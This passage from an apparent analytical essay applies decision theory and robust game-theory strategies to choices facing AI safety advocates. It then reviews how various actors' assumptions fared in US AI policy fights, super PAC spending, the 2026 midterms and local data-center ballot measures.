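A strategist who believes the probability is 80% expects 52 points from the push and 38 from the coalition, so chooses the push. If the true probability is 40%, the expected result is 36 points from the push and 54 from the coalition, so the strategist has chosen the option that is worse by 18 points.

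A large error does no harm if it doesn't change the decision. A strategist who puts the probability at 60% when it is really 10% is off by 50 percentage points but still correctly chooses the coalition. One who puts it at 65% when it is really 60% chooses the wrong strategy, but loses only 2 points. Calculating the break-even point before paying for research therefore helps a strategist judge whether the research could move the estimate across it.

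The calculation also shows the most that research could be worth. If the strategist with the 80% belief could find out for certain whether the other party was united, the expected score would rise from 52 to 62 (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 70). Perfect information is therefore worth 10 points by the strategist's own estimate, and a poll or a few conversations with legislative staff would be worth less.

### When the push itself unites the other party

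The calculation so far assumes that the campaign's actions don't affect the other party's unity. Suppose instead that a push would unite a divided party half the time, because its leaders would call for unity. If the initial probability of unity is 40%, it rises to 70% after a push (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5). With the original scores, the push now averages 48 points instead of 36, only 6 fewer than the coalition. The break-even initial probability of unity falls from 62.5% to 50%.

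Provoking the other side helps the campaign here because a push against a united party scores 60. That score makes sense if the aim is to win an election, since a united opponent is a clear target. It makes less sense if the aim is to pass a law that needs votes from both parties, because the push has then turned possible allies into opponents.

Suppose the campaign gives this outcome its own score of 10. The push is then worth 33 points (0.4 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 10), which is 21 points less than the other strategy, and the break-even probability rises to about 65%. The opponent's response can therefore favor either strategy, and a campaign has to decide whether it is trying to win seats or pass a law before it can tell which strategy is better.

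A push can also hide the strategist's mistake. In this example, a strategist who wrongly believed there was an 80% chance of unity would see a united party 70% of the time after a push, and would probably feel proved right. To check the belief, the strategist would have to look at what the other party's members said and how they voted before the push.

### Robust responses in games

Game theorists have studied how to use a model of an opponent that may be wrong without relying on it completely. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose we think an opponent throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Our best response is to throw paper every time, which would earn an average of 0.25 points a game if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, we lose every game.

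In rock-paper-scissors, throwing each shape at random a third of the time is safe because it breaks even on average against anyone. This is the game's Nash equilibrium strategy, meaning that if both players use it, neither can do better by changing. But it wins nothing on average from an opponent who throws too much rock.

A better compromise is to throw paper two-thirds of the time, rock one-third and scissors never. Against the expected opponent, this wins an average of 0.167 points a game, two-thirds of the best response's gain. Its average loss against any opponent is at most 0.333 points a game, one-third of the best response's worst-case loss.

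Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) showed in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* that a best response can fail badly in poker. They watched seven programs play, typically for 5 million hands each, and built a counter-strategy against each. They then played every counter-strategy against all seven programs and an eighth that was close to equilibrium.

Each counter-strategy beat the program it was designed for, but most did badly against the others. The one designed for a weak program called A60 won 2,170 millibets (thousandths of a small bet) a hand against it, but lost to all seven other programs by between 305 and 701. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750. The near-equilibrium program beat all seven, though by an average of only 64 millibets.

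Even a slightly wrong model of the opponent reduced winnings. Two of the programs were nearly identical, differing only in how long their developers had run the same calculation. A counter-strategy built for one won about 30% less against the other than a counter-strategy built for that opponent did.

To deal with this, Johanson and his colleagues proposed the restricted Nash response. As *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) explains it, we assume the opponent follows our model with probability *p* and otherwise plays rationally, knowing what we believe. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, this means choosing the strategy with the highest value of:

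*p* × (result against the model) + (1 − *p*) × (worst possible result)

In the rock-paper-scissors example, we should play the equilibrium if we trust the model less than 67%. Between 67% and 89%, the compromise is best, and above 89% we should always throw paper.

Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same worst-case loss wins more against the model than a strategy found this way. By varying *p* in poker, they found that giving up a little of the winnings against the model often greatly reduced the worst-case loss.

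In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) describe an especially favorable case from a miniature form of poker, in which a response that gave the model of a flawed opponent a weight of 50% kept 46% of the possible gain with only 6% of the worst-case exposure. Their program also calculates the worst expected loss of each complete strategy before using it, and rejects the strategy if that loss exceeds a set limit. The limit holds even when the model is wrong, though a wrong model can still reduce the program's winnings.

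### Where politics differs from poker

If the campaign could split its effort evenly and collect half of each score, it would get 45 points whether or not the other party was united. Putting 60% into the push would give 48 points against a united party and 40 against a divided one. Compared with a pure push, the 60% split would average 5.6 points less if the chance of a united party is 80%, as the campaign believes, but 7.2 points more if the chance is actually 40%.

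A real campaign may not be able to split its effort like this. If a group runs an advertisement calling the Republican Party corrupt, Republican legislators will remember it when the group asks for their votes a week later. Dividing effort between a partisan push and a bipartisan coalition could easily do worse than committing to either one.

Politics isn't zero-sum. Both parties may want to prevent an AI disaster, and a company may prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones, so planning for an opponent who always does the most damage would rule out useful deals. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the method to games with several players whose interests only partly conflict, and gives each opponent a separate probability of following the model. So a campaign could trust its model of a senator with a long voting record more than its model of a new super PAC.

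The larger problem is lack of data. Johanson and his colleagues could watch millions of hands under fixed rules, while a campaign sees one midterm election every four years and a few important votes in between. Li and Huang found that even their program sometimes had too few observations in short matches to confirm an opponent's weakness. They could calculate exact worst cases only because their games were small, and nobody can list everything Congress, a president and several AI companies might do.

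Weighing the worst case helps a political campaign, even though the mathematics can't give it a guarantee. Before committing to a plan, strategists can write down the opponent's most damaging plausible response and ask how much they would give up to avoid it. They can also favor plans that they can reverse if their model of the opponent turns out to be wrong.

### The dispute over salience and coalitions

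Advocates of AI rules disagree about whether to make AI a prominent issue and whom to work with. Much of this dispute comes from different opponent models:

| Strategy | Main opponent | How it assumes the opponent behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Bargain quietly with the tech right | AI companies and their allies in the administration | They will accept some rules to avoid worse ones |
| Build a populist coalition against corporate power | AI companies, including those that stress safety | They will resist any rule that seriously reduces profits |
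| Apply open partisan pressure | Trump | He retreats from unpopular positions, whoever attacks them |
| Make AI a Democratic issue | Republicans | They are too close to the tech companies to compete for angry voters |
| Keep AI safety apart from other causes | Skeptical voters and legislators, especially Republicans | They will reject safety rules that seem to belong to a left-wing package |

In *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht argues against relying on salience because once voters care about an issue, politicians attach it to causes they already have. Socialists will use AI to attack corporations, and critics of big technology companies will use it to attack those companies. If unemployment rises for reasons other than AI, voters may blame AI anyway. Support for a rule then depends more on the economy and the news than on whether the rule would work.

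Leicht thinks public pressure is good for blocking proposals. Opponents of a moratorium on state AI rules could win just by agreeing that they disliked it, but they split over what Congress should do instead. He would also use pressure for aims that can't succeed without it, such as large-scale redistribution. But he wants to keep treaties and rules for the most advanced AI out of public fights, because he thinks their details matter too much. For issues that will become prominent anyway, such as jobs, he advises preparing sensible policies that politicians can adopt when they need them.

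In *The Devil You Know*, written before the midterms, Leicht recommends a bargain in which the tech right would get federal preemption and safety advocates would get rules for the most advanced AI. He argues that the tech right's influence depends on its expertise, business connections and money, and that it brings the Republicans few voters. Its influence should therefore shrink as more voters care about AI, which gives it a reason to settle early. If safety advocates helped drive it out instead, he expects populists who understand the technology less well to take over. They would also agree more with congressional Republicans, so outsiders would lose the chance to exploit disagreements between Republican camps.

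The weakness of this plan is that it works only if the tech right fears something worse than the bargain. Leicht recognizes this and treats populism as a threat that should push the companies to compromise. But somebody has to make the threat believable, so his quiet strategy depends partly on other people running the loud campaigns he advises against. Others can also raise the issue publicly even if the safety movement stays quiet. Transformer says the movement's habit of working behind the scenes left a vacuum for industry lobbyists and populist politicians to fill.

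Supporters of a populist coalition doubt that the companies will ever bargain seriously. themayadecline, who managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York and now advises Guardrails Alliance, argues that any rule strong enough to reduce extinction risk would also reduce profits, so no leading AI company would be an ally when it mattered. On this view, safety advocates should join the labor movement and the populist left in a long fight against corporate power.

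This is a reasonable prediction about companies' incentives, but it treats each company as one actor. According to Gage's September guide, the largest donor to Guardrails Alliance was an OpenAI employee, who gave $200,000. Companies can also gain from rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. A strategist who expects companies to resist every strong rule would miss both kinds of support.

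*Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* argues more broadly that a populist movement is coming anyway and that reformers should accept some ideological discomfort and work with it. It cites the Civil Rights Act, which it says a conservative president passed because a movement existed. But Lyndon Johnson, who signed the act in 1964, was a Democrat with a largely liberal domestic program, so the example is weak evidence that a movement can sway a hostile president.

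garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, offers better examples of that. Trump backed down on tariffs and on what the post calls the occupation of Minneapolis, both times under intense partisan criticism. The post concludes that when a policy is popular, support from one party makes that party look better without making the policy look worse. It still favors funding right-wing groups that work on AI risk, because they would also raise the issue's salience.

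These examples are about whether Trump gives way, not whether Republican voters keep supporting an idea after Democrats adopt it. In the trade experiments by Ma and Miles, people's support fell when they learned that the other party was in favor. Partisan pressure could therefore lose some Republican support and still get Trump to give way. But two retreats don't show how often he holds firm, and garrison admits it would be very hard to get him to do something he thinks would hurt the stock market.

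Winsor (2026), in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, reports that Democratic strategists consider the backlash against big technology companies an ideal issue for their party, but that its leaders have been reluctant to use it. Saunders, in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, summarizes the opposite view from Dave Vorland of the Chamber of Progress, a center-left technology industry group. Vorland argues that Democrats already lost working-class voters and young men by attacking technology companies. He cites polling by David Shor in which seven large technology companies had an average net favorability of +34, while "Big Tech" had −2.

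The industry group has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and people can like a company's products and still want it regulated. The 36-point difference is still a good reason to test whether attacking a named company works as well as attacking "Big Tech." More important for this strategy, majorities of Republican voters already want more AI regulation. If Republican candidates follow those voters, Democrats won't be able to claim the issue as their own.

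Other safety advocates want to keep the movement out of unrelated politics. They accept that it must argue about licensing, computer chips and treaties, but they think its leaders should stay quiet about immigration, housing or foreign wars. Otherwise, a Republican who is worried about AI may decide that safety rules are part of a political agenda he dislikes. These advocates expect the industry to try to create that impression anyway, and they don't want the movement to help.

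Critics reply that some of these causes aren't separate. Someone who expects AI to cause disaster by first giving a few people extreme power will see limits on corporate and government power as part of AI safety. The advice is easiest to follow when everyone agrees that the causes are unrelated. An experiment could measure how much an advocate's other causes matter by showing Republicans the same argument for AI rules from an advocate who either has or hasn't posted about immigration.

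A campaign could also test the disagreement between Leicht and the populists by privately offering the companies a deal. The deal should include a rule that would cost them significant money, because both models predict that they would accept a cheap one. If several companies agreed to a costly rule in return for preemption, the populist model would look wrong. If they all refused, the campaign would have lost some time but could still attack them publicly. Bargaining would probably be harder if the public attacks came first.

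## How strategists' assumptions fared in AI policy fights, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, safety advocates, AI companies and the White House acted on assumptions about how their opponents would behave. Votes in Congress and the 2026 elections tested several of those assumptions. Whether a campaign won or lost doesn't by itself show whether it predicted its opponents' behavior correctly, so each result needs checking against other explanations.

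### Safety advocates and the Biden administration

In 2023, many safety advocates believed that Congress would do nothing important about AI soon. They thought the quickest way to get rules was to persuade the administration in office, so they took technical proposals to Joe Biden's officials. That October, Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

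Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, writes on his LessWrong page that if AI safety had been more committed to seeking the truth a decade ago, its policy advocates might not have sided with Democrats "in a way that alienated MAGA." He made the remark in parentheses in a message to Resolution, a research organization that was worried about hiring him because of his political posts. The remark supported his argument that a right-wing employee would help Resolution politically, and he offered no evidence for it there.

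Another user replied that larger forces mattered more than anything safety advocates did. This user thinks AI safety was in fairly good shape in 2026, with both parties backing safety bills, but expects it to become partisan by 2028 because most prominent issues in American politics do.

The repeal is the best evidence for Ngo's charge, but Trump revoked dozens of Biden's other orders on many subjects the same day. He would probably have repealed the AI order even if no safety advocate had asked for it. Republicans were also less supportive of formal AI regulation than Democrats in the survey of state legislators from 2021 and early 2022, before the order existed.

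Among voters, the timing doesn't fit the charge well. In the daily survey that Jones describes, Republicans' support for AI development passed Democrats' in December 2024, fourteen months after Biden signed the order but only a month after Trump won the election.

The movement may have lost some goodwill among Republicans in Congress because of the order. One advocate who lobbied there had urged others to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties, and thought that bypassing legislators and going to the White House would backfire. But in 2025 the same advocate found that Republican staffers weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to hear Trump's position.

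Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called licensing advanced AI "the wrong path" in 2024. In July 2026, he and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill to oversee developers of the most advanced models. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Obernolte had spent months trying to get a Democrat to join him. Anyone who assumed that Biden's AI order had permanently turned Republicans against safety rules would have expected a Democrat to be looking for a Republican partner instead.

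Ngo's charge is therefore plausible for the people around Trump, but weak for Republican voters and at least some Republican legislators. No one can know whether different allies in 2023 would have changed the outcome. But looking for a Republican sponsor takes little effort, so it would have been sensible even if it had changed nothing.

### Preemption in 2025

In 2025, supporters of preemption put a moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's main budget bill. The plan depended on Republican senators accepting the moratorium as part of a bill Trump badly wanted, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the opposition, according to Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again*.

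That vote made senators look more united than they were. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Other senators objected for different reasons, some to protect children or the powers of the states, and some because they didn't want to block state laws before Congress had passed a federal one. The vote showed that this moratorium could not pass, but it was weak evidence about which other proposals could.

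The Republican split probably mattered more to the result than public opinion did. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI policy. But popular support isn't enough to move Congress, which has resisted larger majorities on gun background checks.

Opponents of preemption who thought the vote had settled the matter were also wrong. In December, Trump ordered his administration to sue states over their AI laws, which he could do without Congress. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, written while the order was still a draft, pointed out that leaving it unsigned gave Trump leverage over the industry's biggest political donors. Whether or not he used that leverage, the White House and the industry had separate interests,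 which a model that treats them as one actor would miss.

Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, argued that both sides were wrong to think they could win. He expected growing public attention to AI to push each side to the margins of its own coalition. That prediction is hard to check, but he was right that neither side would win quickly. As of July 2026, the White House had still not secured a deal to trade preemption for federal online-safety rules (The Next Web, 2026). States had introduced well over a thousand AI bills in 2025, though most bills never become law.

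Pressure from the White House didn't end the Republican split either. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) describes how the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his race for the state Senate. He is only one legislator, but he is the kind of opponent the budget plan had left out.

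### The Trump administration in 2026

By early 2026, there were good reasons to expect the Trump administration to refuse all oversight of AI companies. It had repealed Biden's executive order on AI and was fighting state AI laws. Transformer noted that the White House's framework for federal legislation had no policy on the risks of the most advanced models, not even a reporting requirement like the one in Blackburn's bill.

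On June 12, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive goods abroad. The company restored the models on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the release of a model at the government's request. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice, although a June executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

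On September 29, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, the White House gave six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, until the end of the year to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

The June action may have been partly a punishment for Anthropic's earlier fight with the administration over surveillance and autonomous weapons. But that doesn't explain the request to OpenAI or an accord that covers several companies. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) listed other signs of a broader change, including plans for a summit on AI risk with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

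Another explanation is alarm about what the new models could do. LawAI, apparently writing about the June action, thinks events surprised the government. It argues that officials scrambled to use legal powers not designed for advanced AI, and gave the company no due process. If so, the administration had no settled policy in either direction, and strategists were trying to predict a decision that officials hadn't expected to make.

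The administration's actions make more sense if it objected less to controlling AI companies than to letting others control them. It sued states, but it was willing to use its own export powers and to sign an agreement that left the president in charge. Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in the same month as the agreement, so the administration had not adopted the safety movement's views. However, this explanation is easy to construct after the fact. A fair test would be whether Trump supports a law, such as the FRONTIER Act, that commits his own officials to fixed procedures.

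Safety advocates who had given up on the administration had little reason to prepare proposals for it, and would have had nothing to offer in June. Advocates who now treat the accord as a lasting commitment could be too optimistic, because it is voluntary and its first deadlines have not yet passed.

### The super PAC networks

After losing in the Senate, much of the industry turned to elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that started in August 2025, supports light regulation and one national standard. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists the network's main donors as the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million together.

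Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's backing. Anthropic gave a related nonprofit $20 million in February (KERA News, 2026) but barred it from spending the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, so both planned on finding allies in both parties.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the AI industry's approach back to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. In this approach, a group raises a huge sum, attacks a few candidates who want rules it opposes, and gives money to friendly or potentially friendly candidates in both parties. Strategists who use this method assume that other politicians will see the attacks and become more cautious.

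Leading the Future doesn't seem to have counted on voters liking the AI industry. The Texas Tribune (2026) described an ad in which the group's Republican arm promoted Chris Gober, a Texas congressional candidate, as a "MAGA warrior." The ad never explicitly mentioned AI and referred only to technology investment that would help defeat China. Gober won the nomination, but his win isn't evidence that Republican primary voters shared his backers' views on AI.

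### New York's 12th District

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator running for Congress in New York City. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. In June, Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher.

Leading the Future got the result it had paid for, but Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. Replacing one supporter of AI safety rules with another is worth $8.1 million only if it deters other politicians from backing such rules. Axios found little sign of that, concluding from the primaries that challenging the industry wasn't politically toxic. But politicians who were deterred would be unlikely to admit it, so a better test is whether fewer legislators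 sponsor AI safety bills in 2027.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that the attacks had backfired. He said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks did bring Bores attention, but Public First spent nearly twice as much promoting him as Leading the Future spent attacking him, which could explain much of his rise. Other outside groups also spent heavily, as the total for the race was more than $40 million.

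Public First's defeat is equally weak evidence about voters. Someone who cared about AI safety could vote for Lasher without giving up the issue, so the result doesn't show that Democrats rejected AI safety. Both networks could have foreseen this problem by asking who was likely to win if Bores lost.

### Why the spending totals differ

Published totals for AI spending in the 2026 elections range from $29 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things. Molly White, who tracks the cryptocurrency and AI industries' political money in *Tech Influence Watch*, warns that contributions, PAC funds and election spending are the same money at three stages, so adding them would count it more than once.

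On election day, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) put the two industries' super PAC spending at $250 million, including $170.5 million from crypto. The remaining $79.5 million from AI is close to the $79 million Sataua reports, but Sataua took that figure from White's tracker, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The smallest figure, from Rouhandeh's *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (2026), covers only direct spending by groups that favor the industry. Rouhandeh names just two candidates who received more than $1 million in support from AI-skeptic groups, and Bores is not one of them. His count of skeptic spending must therefore leave out some of Public First's spending, and subtracting his figure from $79 million would not give a reliable total for the other side.

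| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $526.6 million | White | Contributions from crypto and AI companies and people |
| $250 million | White | Super PAC spending by both industries on federal elections |
| $79 million | Sataua | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats |
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First in primaries |
| $29 million | Rouhandeh | Direct spending by pro-industry AI groups to late October |

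Estimates of Leading the Future's fundraising vary. In April, the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) said it had raised more than $75 million. The larger figure covered more organizations and may have included pledges. The cash in an opponent's federal filings is more useful for predicting how many ads it can buy.

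Fortune (2026) reported in late June that "pro-safety" groups had outspent "pro-innovation" groups, nearly $28 million to $22 million. A few days earlier, the campaign finance tracker OpenSecrets had put spending by Public First's affiliates at only $16.6 million. Fortune's higher figure for safety groups probably includes other organizations and late spending for Bores. By either count, a large share of what headlines called AI money supported stricter rules.

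### The November elections

In July, Leading the Future still had $31 million, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) suggested that the biggest spending might be still to come. That didn't happen. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. By late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge.

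Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers and AI. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. If the network held back for this reason, it corrected its assumptions about voters during the campaign, which few organizations do. It may also have been saving money for later fights, since an unspent fund can still worry politicians.

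Most of the money spent on competitive races backed losing candidates. The table below combines figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Some of the money went to primaries, and the table is incomplete because a few close races were still undecided the morning after the election.

| Race | AI group | Whom it helped | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
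| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and Building the Future | Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future | Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Guardrails Alliance | Don Davis (D) | $612,000 | Won |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Won |
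| Florida 25th | Public First | Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First | Rhett Marques (R) | $960,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,000 | Won |
| Colorado 8th | Public First | Manny Rutinel (D) | $600,000 | Won |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Mike Rogers (R) | Over $1 million | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Susan Collins (R) | $810,000 | Lost |
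| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Ashley Hinson (R) | $171,000 | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | AI groups, including Alliance for a Better Future | Roger Marshall (R) | $81,000 | Lost |

Party explains almost all of these results. Democrats won control of Congress, and the Republican lost every race in the table except Nebraska's, where Ricketts faced an independent. Someone who ignored AI and predicted that every Republican would lose would have been correct for 12 of the 13 rows.

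In Florida's 25th District, Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than three times as much on the Republican as Leading the Future spent on the Democrat, and the Democrat won. In North Carolina's 1st, Public First's camp backed the Democrat and Leading the Future's camp backed the Republican, and the Democrat also won.

Public First called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts." But two of the three Republicans it backed in these races also lost. It did better in Colorado, where it opposed a Republican incumbent. The results leave the network with fewer Republican allies in Congress than it tried to elect, but they don't refute its assumption that it could build support for AI safety in both parties, because a good Republican ally can lose in a bad year for Republicans.

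The populist record is too short to judge. Guardrails Alliance spent its $612,000 attacking Buckhout, and her opponent won, but the opponent was a Democratic incumbent in a Democratic year. MAGA populists had no super PAC of their own. Alliance for a Better Future, which White calls a conservative AI group, is not an obvious substitute because its Kansas ad promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. All four of the group's Senate candidates in the table lost.

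Leading the Future's choice of races also lowered its success rate. A network that gives the most to allies at risk of losing will lose often, even if its money helps them. Rouhandeh attributes the money for Graham to an industry desperate to keep its allies, not to any special record of hers on AI.

Spending by AI groups may even have hurt Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 4.4 points. But Republicans also lost a Senate seat in Kansas, where AI groups spent very little, so the national swing might have been enough to defeat Graham in South Carolina too. An analyst could separate the two effects by comparing Graham's drop from her usual vote share with the drops of other Republicans in the state.

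Safe seats make a network's record look better than it is. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, points out that the AI and crypto super PACs won all the races their candidates were always going to win. Suppose a network backs 40 candidates with a 97% chance of winning each and 10 with a 50% chance each. It should expect about 44 wins. If it wins only two of the close races, it will still have about 41 wins and can advertise an 82% success rate. Comparing its wins with the number forecasters expected would reveal the shortfall.

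Money for candidates who are likely to win anyway may still buy goodwill from people who will vote on AI bills, but the election results can't show whether it did.

Crypto money enlarges both the spending totals and the amount spent on losing campaigns. By the morning after the election, White had counted $74.7 million spent on the losing side of competitive races, but crypto groups had spent more than $64 million of that trying to defeat the Democrat Sherrod Brown in Ohio. AI groups had spent about $7 million on the losing side, according to her figures for individual races.

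### Data centers in the campaign and on the ballot

Democrats assumed that voters' anger about data centers would help them. Newsweek reports that Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent $140 million on advertising against data centers, more than the $79 million that AI super PACs spent in total. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) notes that in Texas, James Talarico wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data centers and Gina Hinojosa wanted a moratorium. Talarico won the Senate race and Hinojosa won the governorship.

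Chow (2026) concludes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centers helped Democrats win. It probably did, but the size of the effect is unknown, because the NBC and Cygnal polls can't settle the question and Democrats also campaigned on prices and corruption.

As further evidence, Newsweek notes that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had pro-AI records. But if 80% of all House Republicans had such records, 12 of any 15 would be expected to have them. A more useful analysis would compare AI boosters with skeptics in similar districts, which Newsweek doesn't do.

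In a Republican primary in Utah, Karianne Lisonbee tried to make Representative Blake Moore's position on a huge proposed data center a central issue. Moore didn't oppose the project outright. He talked about national security and asked for local communities to have a say over water. He won, which suggests that voters may dislike data centers but not enough to replace an incumbent over one.

Ballot measures are better evidence than candidate races of what voters think about data centers, because people vote on the question itself. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes a CNBC count of 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict construction in different ways. The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*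 counts 45 measures, but even if the industry had won all four extra ones, it would have lost 89%.

Towns with a measure on the ballot aren't typical, since somebody had to care enough to put it there. Even so, ordinary polls were enough to predict that data centers would lose heavily. In May, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their community. If opposition averages 70% and varies between towns with a standard deviation of 10 points, it would have to be two standard deviations below average in a town for half the voters there to favor a data center. About 98% of towns, or 40 out of 41, would then vote against one.

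A company that assumed Republican towns would share Trump's enthusiasm would have been badly wrong. The polls gave it reason to expect losses nearly everywhere. Safety advocates could also misread these votes. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters were worried about electricity costs, land use and local control. Someone who votes against a data center for those reasons may have no opinion about testing the models that would run inside it.
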